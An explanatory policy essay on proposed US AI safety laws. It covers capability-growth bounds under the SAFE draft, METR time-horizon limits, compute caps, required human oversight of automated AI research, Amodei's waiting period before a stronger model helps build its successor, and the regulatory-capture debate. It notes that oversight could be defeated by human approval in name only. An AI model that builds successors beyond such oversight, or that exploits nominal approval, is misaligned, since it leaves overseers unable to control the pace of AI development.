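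If companies already need informal permission, a statute could improve their position by setting criteria and a right of appeal. But it would also make the arrangement harder to abandon if it blocked useful models. A licence for release would not have applied to the main model in the July break-in, which OpenAI never planned to release.

The AI Threat Prevention Act avoids that gap by requiring independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys a covered system. It would also ban the most dangerous systems outright, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*. Officials would still need a test to determine whether the ban covers a model, but once they know it does, a ban is simpler to enforce than case-by-case approval.

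### Bounds on the growth of capabilities

Besides sorting models into safe and dangerous ones, the SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards. CAISI could also require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. This would make the speed of change a trigger, so a company could break the rule with a model that would have been acceptable a year later.

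Limiting speed is meant to give people time to study one generation of models before the next arrives. This matters most if AI systems increasingly build their own successors. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" at specified levels, and Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. The oversight requirement is an autonomy trigger, so human approval in name only could defeat it.

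A rule could limit capabilities using METR's time horizon, which now grows about tenfold a year. Allowing one doubling every six months would limit growth to fourfold a year. But whether a model complied would often depend on how its time horizon was measured. If OpenAI's previous model had scored 10 hours, METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would represent growth of 13%, and its highest would represent growth of more than 27-fold. Developers also learn how capable a model is only after much of the training, when stopping has become expensive.

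A limit on inputs is easier to check, because a company can count its computing power in advance. But the limit would have to account for gains in training efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, CAISI could hold a company's effective growth to threefold only by making it halve its computing power every year. Safety research also uses computing power, so a limit on the total could slow the research that the extra time is meant to allow.

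The draft also refers to bounds that companies themselves specify, as California lets companies set the thresholds in their safety frameworks. The power would achieve little unless CAISI could reject a bound that was too generous, because a company could otherwise promise to grow no faster than it already planned to.

Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold by then. If an agent can complete a 40-hour task today, its successors would be able to complete 1,280-hour tasks, equivalent to more than half a working year. The emergency power covers part of this period, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman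 Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as reserved for "a serious and immediate danger". Rapid growth in the time horizon alone would probably not qualify.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different way of limiting speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

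The waiting period combines a capability trigger with a use-based one. It starts when a model is much stronger than its predecessors, but restricts only one use, building another model. Customers could still have the new model immediately. The waiting period is also easier to check than a limit on the rate of growth, because inspectors could look for use of the model in the company's research records. They would still need to define "much stronger" and what counts as helping to build another model. For example, an engineer who asks the new model to correct one line of training code is using it to build its successor, but this is not the kind of help that worries Amodei.

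The plan went much further than Anthropic's October draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, had explained that the draft put older proposals into legislative language and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept, and considered the draft's terms unacceptable.

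Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to serve its own interests. An AI company might support costly rules because it can afford them and its smaller rivals can't. A $5 million evaluation adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but more than a third to the cost of a $14 million one, roughly the price of training with 10²⁵ operations. The charge could therefore reasonably be made against the low compute threshold in Anthropic's October draft, at least if small developers had to pay for full evaluations.

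The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would hurt the leading companies most. If competitors abroad did not have to wait, a 90-day delay could use up 43% to 75% of the four-to-seven-month lead that AISI measured over open-weight models. Anthropic could still gain if the rule slowed OpenAI and Google more than itself, or if the promise of regulation made customers trust it. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for some parts of Anthropic's proposals, but it does not show that any of them would make the public less safe. Lawmakers can test each part by asking whether a small developer with a harmless model would have to pay to comply, and whether it would stop Anthropic from doing something profitable.
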